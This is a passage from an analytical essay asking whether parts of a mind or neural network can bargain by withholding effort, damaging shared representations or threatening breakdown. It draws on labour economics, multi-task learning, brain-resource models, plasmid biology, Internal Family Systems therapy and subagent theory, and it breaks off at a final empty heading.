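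Research on real strikes should also make us cautious about the comparison. Cramton and Tracy (1994), in *The Determinants of U.S. Labor Disputes*, found support for a model in which unions strike more often after real wages have fallen and when unemployment is low. Workers seem to strike partly because they have been treated badly and partly because they can afford to hold out. Yet an earlier study of a large sample of union agreements, *Strikes and Wages* (1988), found no systematic relation between strike outcomes and the wages that followed. If it is hard to show that strikes improve terms even when there are written contracts to compare, it will be harder still to show that a depressed parent, let alone a neglected drive, gets better terms by withholding effort.

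The evidence makes it plausible that visible loss of effort sometimes brings people help, but it offers much weaker support for the claim that depression exists for that purpose.

### What else makes effort disappear?

People stop making an effort for many reasons unrelated to bargaining. In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that the feeling of mental effort reflects an opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same mental capacity. Revision feels hard to a student with a phone on her desk because her attention could be on the phone. The work will feel easier if she leaves the phone in another room, even if she has had no fun for a month.

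Fatigue and illness are simpler explanations for low effort than bargaining. A tired person needs rest regardless of who benefited from her work, and someone with influenza will be listless even if her life has gone well.

Illness can also affect mood, so it is hard to separate from depression. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that inflammation is associated with the bodily symptoms of depression but not with symptoms of mood and thought. In their own data, grip strength was most strongly associated with symptoms such as loss of interest and feeling down, even when they controlled for white blood cell count, a sign of inflammation. Loss of interest is therefore probably not just a side effect of inflammation, but this does not show that a part of the mind is withholding effort to bargain.

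Depression may also have some other useful function. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* (Patten, 2018) lists several that researchers have suggested, including saving and redirecting energy. An animal that rests when nothing it tries is working may be saving energy, not demanding anything of anyone.

These explanations make different predictions about what should bring effort back.

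| Explanation | What should restore effort | What should not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Strike by a neglected component | Better terms for that component | Rest on the old terms |
| Opportunity cost | Removing the tempting alternative | Making up for past neglect |
| Fatigue | Rest | Better terms without rest |
| Illness | Recovery from the illness | Better terms while still ill |
| Saving energy | Better prospects of success | Better terms in a project that still looks hopeless |

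Ordinary experience rarely distinguishes between the explanations in the table. A holiday provides rest, removes the work, and lets a person do things she has neglected, so most of the explanations are consistent with holidays helping with burnout.

An experiment could provide better evidence. Students could each plan a Saturday treat and then do the same week of revision. On Friday, the researchers would ask a randomly chosen half to give up the treat and spend Saturday resting quietly. On Monday, everyone would return to the same work with the same distractions. If the students who had given up their treat worked less hard, fatigue and distraction would be unlikely explanations.

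They might still be behaving like Salamon's bank because they have learned that the treats they plan don't happen. To check, the researchers could give everyone the next treat before work starts. Doubts about whether it would arrive should then no longer matter, but a strike over the lost Saturday should continue until something makes up for it.

The same difference appears in what people can still do. Salamon thinks burnt-out people can still do things that appeal to them directly, as we would expect if the rest of the mind has only stopped lending to the planner. Hagen's theory is about a loss of interest in nearly everything, which is more like a general strike.

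### Can a single drive go on strike?

Hagen's strikers are whole people. A mother, for example, can stop her own work without anyone's help. It is much less clear what a drive could withhold alone. Hunger cannot stop the rabbit's legs when fear makes it run. Hunger does supply the urge to find food, which keeps the whole rabbit alive, but withholding that urge would first defeat hunger's own purpose. A factory worker on strike gives up his wages but escapes work he would rather not do, whereas a drive gets no such relief because its work is the pursuit of its own goal.

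The drives might withhold energy together, as the rest of the mind does in Salamon's model. That threat would fail the test of being available to the component alone, because any drive that was doing well under the planner could keep supplying energy. It would also be hard to target, since someone who loses interest in nearly everything does less for her neglected wishes as well as for her career. This resembles the case in which B could drain energy only from the whole animal and gained no advantage over A.

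Natural selection is less likely to favour withholding effort between drives than between spouses. A husband and wife can have different evolutionary interests, so a tactic that gets one of them more help could spread even if it did some harm to the other. Drives in one body leave the same descendants, so selection should favour withholding effort between them only if the whole animal does better as a result, perhaps because the tactic stops the animal from neglecting something important. Livnat and Pippenger's work on conflict within the brain allows for that possibility.

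A strike inside one person may also reveal less. Clara's month of withdrawal was useful because her family could not tell how badly off she was. If the planner already registers how hungry or lonely a person is, it needs no proof. A strike is still possible in that case. *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* shows that a fully informed and rational union and firm can go through several periods of strikes before they agree. In that model, the union strikes because of how striking affects the later terms.

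A drive's threat to withhold effort is more credible the less it would lose by carrying it out. In the example where A always has control, B loses nothing by striking if A leaves it nothing. Now suppose that A leaves B 5% of each hour, and that a strike would eventually raise this to 20%. During the strike B gets 5% of 0.6, or 3%. With δ = 0.9, B would be willing to strike for up to 16 hours. If A were already leaving it 10%, B would strike for at most 9. A controlling drive that wanted to avoid a long strike would therefore do better to leave its rival a little than nothing.

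## Can a component bargain by damaging representations that all components share?

When a drive ends its strike, the energy it withheld becomes available again, but damage to a representation that all the drives use can outlast the dispute. For example, hunger and fear both rely on the rabbit's memory of the meadow, hunger to find clover and fear to find the burrow. If fear could damage that memory whenever hunger took too much, hunger would have a reason to take less.

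Fear might damage a shared memory by overwriting it, as when one bad fright makes an animal avoid a good feeding place. Or it might send a false signal, such as an alarm about a fox that isn't there. Researchers have measured overwriting mainly in neural networks, while economists have modelled what happens when brain systems can misreport their needs.

### How learning one task harms another

A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. Each task has a loss, which measures how badly the network does on it, and a gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. A training step lowers a task's loss by moving the weights opposite to that task's gradient.

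Suppose a network has two weights, and the loss gradients are (1, 0) for task 1 and (−0.6, 0.8) for task 2. A gradient descent step of size η on task 2 changes the weights by (0.6η, −0.8η). Task 2's loss falls by about η. Task 1's loss depends only on the first weight, which increases by 0.6η, so task 1's loss rises by about 0.6η.

A single step can still reduce both losses. If training steps against the sum of the two gradients, (0.4, 0.8), both losses fall by about 0.4η. This works because the gradients are equally long. If task 2's gradient were three times as long, the sum would be (−0.8, 2.4), and a step against it would raise task 1's loss by about 0.8η.

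*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) made this description of the problem standard. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, and here it is −0.6. The paper's hypothesis was that conflict does most harm when one gradient is much longer than the other and the losses curve sharply, because a step then helps the dominant task less, and hurts the other more, than one would predict from the gradients. Its method removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Task 1's gradient becomes (0.64, 0.48), and a small step in the opposite direction to this new gradient lowers task 1's loss without changing task 2's. Some later methods choose the combined step with a bargaining formula.

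### How large is the harm in practice?

In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on one subject at a time and then tested it on four. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and gets rewards for good ones.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
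|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.0% | 34.9% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| Fine-tuning on science | 74.6% | 43.5% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| Fine-tuning on logic | 78.4% | 36.0% | 35.0% | 14.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on science | 83.2% | 48.5% | 31.0% | 15.9% |

Fine-tuning on science reduced the model's accuracy in logic by two-thirds, but reinforcement learning on science did not reduce it. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the weights far less, and that its changes for different subjects were almost at right angles to each other, so progress in one subject hardly disturbed another. Accuracy in logic was 9% after fine-tuning on the subjects one after another, compared with 34% after fine-tuning on all of them together. These results come from a single model with 1.5 billion weights, so the effects may differ in size in larger models.

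One task can also suffer when the tasks' gradients do not conflict. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) trained a network to predict both the hardness and the electrical resistivity of alloys, and the two tasks' gradients were almost exactly at right angles. As the number of resistivity examples grew from 5,000 to 25,000, the share of the variation in hardness that the network explained fell from 0.866 to 0.756. Resistivity probably dominated the training, because hardness had only about 800 examples.

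Gradients that agree overall can still pull individual weights in opposite directions, as (3, 1) and (3, −1) do with the second weight. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found a lot of this interference even between different wordings of the same task. It also cites large studies in which ordinary training did as well as special multi-task methods once researchers had tuned how much each task counted in training. Some of the harm in earlier experiments may therefore have come from poor settings. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) attributes the conflict to weight sharing itself. The two views are compatible, since good settings can reduce the harm even when the shared space is too small for all the tasks.

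The case closest to lasting damage is a single model that Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained on eight Atari games in *One Model for All Tasks*. It mastered simple games such as Pong, but its performance on harder ones such as Seaquest improved at first and then collapsed. At the same time, many more of its neurons became almost inactive, and the network lost much of its ability to learn. Pu and colleagues attribute this partly to the simple games, whose gradients overwhelmed those of the hard ones. The most effective fix was to send inputs to separate experts, so that the games shared less of the network.

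Conflicting gradients are poor evidence that two tasks are rival parties. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) found that gradients can conflict even more between individual examples than between tasks, and no one would say that each photograph in a data set has its own interests. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) does interpret conflict as a sign of competing demands, in networks that predict properties of molecules. But this interpretation was reliable only when both tasks used the same molecules. When the researchers split the molecules between the tasks, the gradients became a worse and worse guide to how the tasks were related.

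### What could a system gain by lying?

A false signal is useful only if the sender knows something that the receiver does not. Brocas and Carrillo (2008), in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, model a brain in which one system has this advantage. Their preliminary 2005 slides describe a forward-looking planner and an impulsive system that cares only about the present. Only the impulsive system knows how much it would enjoy consuming something today, so it can exaggerate that enjoyment to the planner.

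The planner's best reply is to require extra work in exchange for consumption. Suppose an evening out is worth four hours of extra work to the impulsive system when it badly wants company, and two hours when it is merely restless. If the planner allows an evening out on request, it will get a request every day. If it demands three hours of extra work first, the impulsive system will ask only when it badly wants to go. The 2006 working paper summarizes this rule as working more today if you want to consume more today. If the problem is instead that some temptations are too strong, the best rule is a cap on consumption.

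The slides list the hierarchy and the impulsive system's private knowledge as modelling choices not yet supported by evidence. They also note that the model has no individual rationality (participation) constraint. The impulsive system can't refuse the planner's rules, so Brocas and Carrillo didn't need to specify what it would get by refusing.

*Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) considers several systems that draw on one limited supply of processing resources. Suppose the supply is 1 and the brain must listen, read and control a movement at the same time. The movement needs the whole supply. Listening and reading each need some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and only the system doing the task has information about how much it needs. A coordinator divides the supply to minimize the sum of the squared shortfalls.

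If listening and reading each need 0.3, the three needs add up to 1.6, which is 0.6 too much. A coordinator that knew this would leave each system 0.2 short, so listening and reading would get 0.1 each and the movement 0.8. If the coordinator instead relies on reports, and listening reports a need of 0.6, the total shortage appears to be 0.9, or 0.3 for each system. Listening then gets the full 0.3 it needs, reading gets nothing, and the movement gets 0.7.

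In the best rule that Alonso and colleagues found, a system's own report cannot raise its cap. Here, listening and reading are each guaranteed 0.2, and either can get more only if the other needs less than that. If reading needs just 0.05, for example, listening can have up to 0.30. When both need 0.3, both get 0.2, and neither can get more by misreporting its need. Securing honest reports makes the allocation worse, because the movement gets only 0.6 and the squared shortfalls add up to 0.18, rather than the 0.12 possible with full information.

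The coordinator can supply all the systems at steady rates and redirect the flow when one stops consuming. Each system takes resources until it has enough, so the systems do not have to send messages for this to work.

Exaggeration could also benefit a system later, since in the model a system that needed a lot in one period gets a higher cap in the next. Alonso and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the coordinator finds out at the end of each period what every system really needed, perhaps from how well it performed. A coordinator that had only the reports would be easier to fool.

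The reading system's guarantee of 0.20 reflects how much the coordinator values its task. It resembles a fallback payoff, but the system does not get it by threatening anything. If reading mattered a fifth less to overall performance, its guarantee would fall from 0.20 to 0.09, and listening's would rise to 0.27.

A system could still lie out of spite. When reading needs only 0.05, it could keep taking resources until it had 0.2, then discard the extra 0.15. Listening would lose 0.10 and movement 0.05, but reading would lose nothing, because systems in the model can discard unneeded resources without loss. Alonso and colleagues exclude this by assuming that an indifferent system does what is best for the coordinator. Without that assumption, reading could make a threat alone and carry it out without loss to itself.

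Lying would still be a poor substitute for an exit. Reading's own payoff is the same whether it lies or not, so lying gives it no fallback. The systems in this model also need not have any information that other systems exist, so reading could not lie only when listening had treated it badly.

### What lasting damage would do to a deal

The two drives from the earlier examples, with equal chances of control and square-root payoffs, do know about each other. Now suppose that a breach leads to damage that reduces what an hour can provide from 1 to 0.8, for good. The drive that breaks the deal still takes the full hour today. After that, each drive takes all of the 0.8 when it has control, so

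v = ½√0.8 = 0.447.

With this threat, equal sharing survives if δ is at least 0.293/(1−0.447) = 0.530, compared with 0.586 without it. At δ = 0.5 equal sharing still narrowly fails, but the drive in control keeps only about 0.55 of the hour instead of 0.64, and each drive averages 0.706 an hour instead of 0.700.

That is a small gain, and it lasts only as long as nobody carries out the threat. If the damage happens and the drives then make a new deal, they have only 0.8 of the hour to divide. Unless further damage is possible, they have also lost the threat that made them share more equally. Every payoff shrinks in the same proportion, so equal sharing again needs a δ of 0.586. At δ = 0.5, the drive in control keeps 64% of what is left, and each drive's payoff averages 0.626.

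A strike has neither drawback, because ending it restores both the whole hour and the threat of another strike. The injured drive can also offer to end a strike in return for better terms, which gives the other drive a reason to grant them, but it cannot make that offer after damaging the shared representations.

Causing the damage also lowers the injured drive's own average, from 0.5 to 0.447 if the deal has failed and the drives are taking turns. It might cause the damage anyway if it expected a new deal worth 0.626 afterwards, and no cooperation at all if it held back. Ben's threat to obstruct Ada worked the same way. But both drives would do better to forget the breach and return to a deal worth 0.700, so the threat is hard to believe if they can talk before the damage happens. They would gain from returning to the deal in every later hour, whereas the potters would have saved themselves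 only 13 bad days.

A badly neglected drive has less to lose from damage, as it does from a strike. Suppose again that drive A always has control and leaves drive B 5% of each hour. Damage that reduces the hour to 0.8 of its original value lowers B's payoff from 0.224 to 0.200 and A's from 0.975 to 0.872, so A loses about four times as much. If the threat of further damage then made A leave B 20% of what remained, B would have 16% of the original hour, more than three times what it had before, so even permanent damage could be worth causing.

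### Is interference a threat at all?

In known cases of interference, one task improves or holds steady while another gets worse. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on science, its science performance rose 8.6 percentage points while its logic performance fell 21. Similarly, performance on Pong stayed stable while performance on Seaquest collapsed. The damage in this example is different because it makes every component worse off, including the drive that causes it. Overwriting is more like taking a shared resource for one task than ruining it for all of them, and a task that benefits from this can do it without being provoked.

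A task also has no control over whether it damages the shared representations. Its examples change the weights only when the training procedure uses them, and the people who design that procedure choose the mixture and the order. While Zhu and colleagues were training their model on science, the training data contained no logic examples, so logic had no influence on the weights. The most neglected task, which would lose the least if the network were damaged, is therefore also the least able to damage it. A drive in an animal may be better able to cause damage, since a fright can change what the animal remembers regardless of which drive was in control beforehand. But the drive would still need to cause the damage itself, rather than rely on an outside event such as a predator appearing.

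Overwriting does even worse on the test of whether the harm depends on treatment. Each single-subject run began with the same original model, so training on logic had not affected science before training on science harmed logic. Training on logic left science roughly unchanged. In the simplest form of training, a task's gradient depends only on the current weights and the examples in use, so the same examples will change two networks with the same weights in the same way, whatever the other tasks did in the past.

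Past treatment could still matter indirectly, through the weights. Suppose that training task 1 has made task 2 worse. With squared-error loss, a task's gradient grows in proportion to its error, other things being equal. In the two-weight example, joint training starts to harm task 1 once task 2's gradient is more than about 1.7 times as long as task 1's. Enough neglect of task 2 would therefore end up harming task 1.

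The Atari results show that neglected tasks do not reliably have this effect. The simple games, which the model had already learned well, overwhelmed the hard ones. Even when a neglected task does damage the shared representations, the other tasks' updates do not adjust to prevent it, because their gradients contain no information about later harm to those tasks. Only the designers respond to the harm, by changing the data mix or the weight on each task. They do so because they want good results on all the tasks, and they would have the same reason even if no task could deliberately harm another.

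## Can the threat of a general breakdown do the work of an exit?

A rabbit that has lost part of its memory of the meadow can still feed and hide, though less well, but a rabbit that has collapsed can do neither. Every component does badly in such a breakdown, and for simplicity we can give each a payoff of zero while it lasts.

Suppose either drive could cause a permanent breakdown whenever the other broke their deal. The fallback payoff v would then be 0 for both, and equal sharing would survive at any δ of at least 0.293. With contested control as the fallback, equal sharing requires a δ of at least 0.586, and in the earlier examples neither a strike nor damage to shared representations lowered this minimum below 0.478.

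### Would a drive carry out the threat?

Suppose fear has just taken a whole hour that it should have shared. If hunger responds by causing a permanent breakdown, it gets nothing from then on, whereas if it holds back, it keeps its turns in control, which are worth 0.5 an hour. Hunger does better by holding back, so its threat is not credible and v stays at 0.5.

A short breakdown followed by a return to equal sharing does not help either. Hunger would start one only if it averaged at least 0.5 over the breakdown and the sharing that followed. Fear goes through the same hours and returns to the same deal, so it would also average at least 0.5, no worse than under contested control. At δ = 0.9, hunger would accept at most three hours of breakdown, and both drives would then average 0.52.

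The punishment is harsher than contested control only if hunger gets better terms afterwards. If the new split is 65% for hunger and 35% for fear, hunger would accept four hours of breakdown. Averaged from the start of the breakdown, hunger would get 0.53 and fear 0.39. This threat has the same weakness as Ben's obstruction of Ada, because both drives would do better by adopting the new split immediately.

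Drives with δ = 0.9 don't need the threat, since they can share equally without it. At δ = 0.5 the threat would be useful, but even one hour of breakdown is too great a loss, because hunger would need the whole of every later hour just to break even. More elaborate schemes, which also punish hunger for holding back, can do better in theory, but the drives would have just as much reason to abandon them.

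### Destroying value a little at a time

Economists have studied bargainers who can destroy what they are bargaining over. In *Strategic Bargaining with Destructive Power*, Manzini considers a union and a firm that take turns proposing how to divide the firm's profits. Each time the firm rejects an offer, the union can permanently destroy part of the profits before the firm makes a counteroffer.

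Suppose δ is 0.9 and the union would destroy a tenth of the remaining profits after each rejection. The union then asks for 70% at the start and the firm accepts at once, so nothing is destroyed. Without this power, the union would get 53%. The threat is credible because the union does better by carrying it out. After destroying a tenth, it can expect 57% of the original profits in the next round. If it held back, the firm would stop believing the threat, and the union could expect only 47%.

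Threatening damage works only if the union can always do more. If the union had one act of destruction left, carrying it out would leave it with the same share of a smaller profit, so it would not go through with it. The firm would therefore ignore the last threat, which would make the one before it pointless, and so on back to the first. A breakdown that destroys everything at once is a last act of this kind. A drive that could repeatedly make the agent slightly worse off would have a more credible threat than one that could only make the agent collapse.

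Even then, the outcome depends on what the parties expect. Manzini's model has another equilibrium in which the union never destroys anything and gets its usual 53%. *Money Burning and Multiple Equilibria in Bargaining* (Avery and Zemsky, 1994) and *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) are among the related papers whose models also allow several outcomes. According to Manzini, a bargainer in these models can impose costs on the other, as strikers do, without damaging what they are dividing.

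Parties sometimes carry out the threat of destruction. Busch, Shi and Wen, in *Bargaining with surplus destruction*, found equilibria in which the parties delay agreement or actually destroy value, despite having complete information. The comparison with drives is also imperfect because the union and firm in Manzini's model bargain over a single deal that binds them once they agree, whereas a deal between hunger and fear has to be maintained continuously.

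### Taking the decision away from the drive

Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, list three ways to make a threat credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing future payoffs, and manipulating risk. He also shows that a credible threat need not hurt its target more than its maker. So the problem with hunger's threat is that hunger would rather not cause a breakdown when the time comes, not the mere fact that a breakdown hurts hunger as much as it hurts fear.

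An automatic trigger solves this by removing the choice. If the rabbit's body shut down whenever one drive had taken too much for too long, neither drive could call off the shutdown, and v really would be zero. But the trigger would have to detect that a drive had taken too much. Exhaustion doesn't do this, because a rabbit that has run for hours may collapse whether fear took too much or a fox was chasing it the whole time.

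A threat can also work when chance partly decides whether it is carried out. Schelling (1980) describes this in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". A country that could never credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still create "a risk that one does not completely control". This gives its opponent a reason to back down, although neither side would choose war.

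A fairly small risk of breakdown can be enough to sustain equal sharing. Suppose a breach leads to permanent breakdown with probability p, and otherwise to contested control. The fallback payoff v is then 0.5(1−p). At δ = 0.5, equal sharing requires v to be at most 0.414, which holds when p is at least about 17%.

The risk of a breakdown could come from the conflict itself. A rabbit that keeps switching between feeding and hiding may do both so badly that the fox catches it. This risk passes the test of credibility because neither drive has to decide to cause the breakdown, and the test of depending on treatment because the breakdown is less likely if the drives keep to their deal. The risk lowers both drives' fallbacks equally, so it helps an equal deal last but favours neither drive.

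Badly treated drives can sometimes gain more from the risk of a general breakdown. Suppose hunger gets 10% of every hour, worth 0.316 to it, and wants an equal share, worth 0.707. It would accept up to a 55% risk of breakdown to get it. Fear gets 0.949 from its larger share and would accept at most a 25% risk to keep it. If the danger grows as they struggle, fear should give in first, provided each side knows roughly how much risk the other will accept.

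A drive that gets nothing at all loses nothing in a breakdown, so it can credibly threaten a certain breakdown without leaving anything to chance. But fear can remove that threat by leaving hunger just 1% of each hour. Hunger then gets 0.1 an hour, which it would lose if the rabbit collapsed. The threat of certain breakdown therefore protects hunger from getting nothing, but not from getting very little. If a component is suffering so much that collapse would be a relief, however, the others would have to offer it something better than collapse, just as they would have to match a real outside option.

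### What accidents cost

History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* objects that Schelling's threat really does leave the disaster to chance. An automatic trigger has a similar problem if it can go off when nobody has broken the deal.

To find the cost, we can add up the payoffs from all hours instead of averaging them. At δ = 0.9, equal sharing is worth 0.707/(1−0.9) = 7.07 in total, and unrestrained grabbing is worth 5.0. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of an accidental, permanent breakdown after each hour. The next hour then counts for only 0.9·0.95 = 0.855 as much as the present one, so equal sharing is worth

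0.707/(1−0.855) = 4.88.

The drives would be better off without the trigger, even if each then took everything it could. They would do equally well with or without the trigger at an accident rate of 4.6%. This rate is lower for more patient drives, about 0.4% if δ is 0.99, because they have more to lose from a permanent breakdown.

If the agent recovers after ten hours and the drives resume sharing, a 5% accident rate lowers the total to 5.47. That is better than grabbing, but still poor for drives that could have shared equally without any trigger.

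It is fairer to compare the trigger with the best deal the drives could make without it. At δ = 0.5, that deal gives them 0.700 an hour, so a trigger that allows equal sharing is worth having only if permanent accidents happen in less than about 1% of hours. At δ = 0.4, the deal gives them 0.677 an hour, and the trigger is worth having at accident rates up to almost 7%. An unreliable trigger is therefore most useful to impatient drives, which get least from cooperating without it.

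### Plasmids that kill the cells that lose them

Some bacteria face a real threat of breakdown if they lose a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that they carry in addition to their chromosome. When a cell divides, a daughter may fail to inherit a copy. Many plasmids carry a toxin–antitoxin module, a pair of genes for a poison and its antidote. The poison outlasts the antidote, so the cell needs the plasmid to keep making more antidote. A daughter without the plasmid soon runs out of antidote, and the remaining poison can kill it.

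Biologists accepted this account for decades without seeing it happen, though some doubted it. *Post-segregational Killing and Phage Inhibition Are Not Mediated by Cell Death* (2018) argued that early experiments gave little evidence that the poison kills at natural levels. In *Single-cell evidence for plasmid addiction mediated by toxin–antitoxin systems* (2024), Fraikin and Van Melderen answered this by fluorescently labelling a plasmid in *E. coli* and filming the cells as they divided.

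The *ccd* module makes a poison that breaks the cell's DNA. In one experiment, plasmids with the module were lost about as often as plasmids without it (31 times in some 29,000 divisions, compared with 29 times in 32,000), so the module did not prevent loss. But cells that lost a plasmid with the module stopped dividing normally and showed signs of DNA damage, while cells that lost a plasmid without it carried on as usual.

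Natural losses were too rare for the researchers to follow these cells, so they used an enzyme to destroy the plasmid in a whole population. Of 41 cells that lost a plasmid with *ccd*, 22 failed to produce a growing colony and 19 recovered. Disabling the poison removed the effect. Six other modules were deadlier, with survival ranging from about 4% to roughly one cell in 7,000. This is strong evidence that the modules kill cells that lose the plasmid, although most of it comes from losses that the researchers caused.

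A plasmid can kill a cell that it is no longer in, which *A mathematician's guide to plasmids* calls spiteful behaviour. The guide points out that the cell is without the plasmid whether it lives or dies, so killing it does the lost plasmid no harm. The death can also help copies of the plasmid in other cells by removing a competitor. *The plasmid-host fitness landscape* adds that the killing modules matter most for plasmids with few copies per cell, which are the most likely to be lost.

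The poison acts automatically once the plasmid is gone, when the plasmid has nothing left to lose, and the plasmid needs no help from the cell's other components to make the threat. But the poison acts only on that loss, however the plasmid was treated before. Fraikin and Van Melderen found about 2.5 copies per cell with or without *ccd*, so the module keeps the plasmid in the cell but does not increase its share. A hunger that could kill any rabbit that lost it would be just as safe from removal, but might still go largely unsatisfied. Hunger also lacks the plasmid's copies in other cells, which can benefit from the death.

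The same experiments included a component that can leave. Some *E. coli* carry a dormant virus in their chromosome, and DNA damage can activate it. When such cells lost a plasmid with *ccd*, 58% of them burst, and the number of virus particles rose about a thousandfold. Unlike drives, the virus has a real outside option, because its particles can infect other bacteria.

### Firefighters, panic and dissociation

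The nearest psychological counterpart comes from Internal Family Systems, a therapy that Richard Schwartz developed. It describes the mind as a collection of parts. "Exiles" carry painful feelings such as shame, and "managers" try to keep those feelings out of everyday life. "Firefighters" react when the feelings break through, for example with a binge, heavy drinking or a sense of being cut off from oneself.

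Internal Family Systems therapy describes the exile's distress as more like an automatic alarm than a threat to make everyone suffer if the exile is shut away for too long. *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress* (Ally, Veltz and colleagues, 2026) says that a shamed exile causes intense distress, which sets off protective responses such as harsh self-criticism. The protecting parts are trying to contain the pain, and no part is using it to bargain.

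The therapy does predict that these reactions depend on how the exile is treated. According to Wikipedia's *Internal Family Systems Model*, a protective part can take on a less extreme role once the exile has let go of its burdens. If so, firefighters pass the third test, at least indirectly.

Clinical trials have not tested this prediction. In *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*, Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) assigned 60 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder to either Internal Family Systems group therapy or a nature-based stress reduction programme. Symptoms fell in both groups, and the difference between them was not significant, so the trial gives no reason to think that working with parts was what helped. Patients in the Internal Family Systems group did attend more sessions and were more satisfied. IFS Institute's *New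 Research Milestone* reports that the institute's non-profit partner funded the trial, and describes clinical research on the therapy as still at an early stage.

Ally and colleagues came closer to the question by measuring how kindly patients treated themselves. Among 30 patients in the same group programme, those whose self-compassion and ability to step back from their thoughts increased most also tended to have larger falls in trauma symptoms. But the study had no comparison group and measured both changes at the same time, so feeling better may have made patients kinder to themselves. It measured kindness towards the whole self, and did not record how often anyone panicked or dissociated.

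Clients' reports about their parts are also weak evidence. Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, note that therapists encourage clients to speak from the perspective of each part and tell them what to call it. A client who then describes what her firefighter part wants may be reporting something she noticed or something she learned in therapy. They also worry that dividing the self this way could harm people who already have trouble telling what is real.

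Panic and dissociation, in which people feel detached from themselves or their surroundings, may not be breakdown states. A rabbit that bolts in panic has stopped feeding, but bolting is what its fear promotes. Dissociation may disrupt a person's day while sparing her some pain. If one component benefits, the episode is closer to that component seizing control, and its v is not zero. Panic also seems prone to false alarms, since strong coffee can bring on an attack in some susceptible people. Each false alarm adds to the harm from accidents without punishing any breach.

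A direct test could recruit people who have frequent episodes and can name a wish they have long neglected, such as a wish for company. For two months, a randomly chosen half would spend two evenings a week on that wish, and the other half would spend the same evenings on something else they enjoy. If episodes became rarer only in the first group, they would seem to depend on how that wish was treated, not just on rest or pleasure. Even so, loneliness might make panic more likely, as hunger makes a binge more likely, without any part of the mind making a threat.

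## What fallback do existing models of composite agents and neural networks assume?

Several published models treat an agent or a neural network as a set of bargaining parts. Each model must specify what each part gets if the bargain fails. Many then apply the Nash bargaining formula, the formula used earlier to divide the potters' earnings.

Suppose two components have a total payoff of 1 to divide, and that without a deal the first gets d₁ and the second gets d₂. The Nash bargaining solution chooses the payoffs u₁ and u₂ that maximize (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). If the disagreement point (d₁, d₂) is (0, 0), the product is u₁(1 − u₁), which is largest at u₁ = 0.5, so the split is (0.5, 0.5). If the disagreement point is (0.2, 0), the product is (u₁ − 0.2)(1 − u₁), which is largest at u₁ = 0.6, so the split is (0.6, 0.4).

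Nash derived the formula from four conditions. No other available outcome may be better for one party and at least as good for the rest. Parties in identical positions must get identical payoffs. The agreement must stay the same if options the parties would not have chosen are removed, or if one party's payoffs are measured in different units. All four conditions govern how to get from a disagreement point to an agreement, so the disagreement point must be specified separately.

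### A veto on every change

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) uses the present state of affairs as the fallback. Wentworth imagines someone who would not swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but would swap either for a pizza with both. No single ranking of pizzas explains this, because the person keeps whichever of the two they have. A committee of two explains it if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and the committee makes a change only if neither objects. Wentworth argues that such a committee, if it has enough members, can represent any preferences without cycles among a finite number of options.

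A veto does well on the first two of our tests because a member can use it without help and then gets whatever the agent has now. But it is hard to see how a drive could have one. Hunger's veto would keep the rabbit feeding when a fox appeared, and once the rabbit was hiding, fear's veto would keep it in the burrow until it starved. A veto also can't preserve hunger's present payoff, since the rabbit gets hungrier the longer it hides.

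Wentworth later changed his mind about the committee. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with a colleague, argues that members would do better to trade away some of their vetoes. In its example, two people, David and John, get these payoffs from a pizza they share.

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose John and David start with cheese and get three offers to swap, each equally likely to be for mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy. They accept the first offer, whatever it is. After that, John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Each averages 2.19, and they sometimes end up with mushroom although both would rather have pepperoni.

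If both give up those vetoes, John averages 2.44 and David 2.22. To balance the gains, they can agree that David gives up his veto with a probability of two-thirds. They then get anchovy exactly as often as before, and the contract only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. Each averages 2.30. Trades like these continue until the committee behaves like a single agent with one ranking of the pizzas.

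In this example, if John gives up his veto and David gives up his with any probability between 0.42 and 1, both do better than before. John prefers a probability of 1, and David prefers the lowest one John will accept. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that "all we have left is a bargaining problem". The old vetoes still affect the terms, because they determine what each person gets if the two cannot agree on a contract.

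The contract also needs an enforcer. Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza, and the last offer is anchovy. John promised not to object, but objecting is worth 2 to him and keeping his word is worth only 1. With limited commitment he would break the contract, and David, expecting this, might not sign it. *Why Not Subagents?* assumes that the members can bind or modify themselves, or that a designer, evolution or training completes their preferences beforehand. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* objects instead that the argument covers only one decision rule, a short-sighted veto on any change that is immediately worse for some member. An agent with incomplete preferences could follow another rule and so might have no reason to complete them.

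### A training step that might not happen

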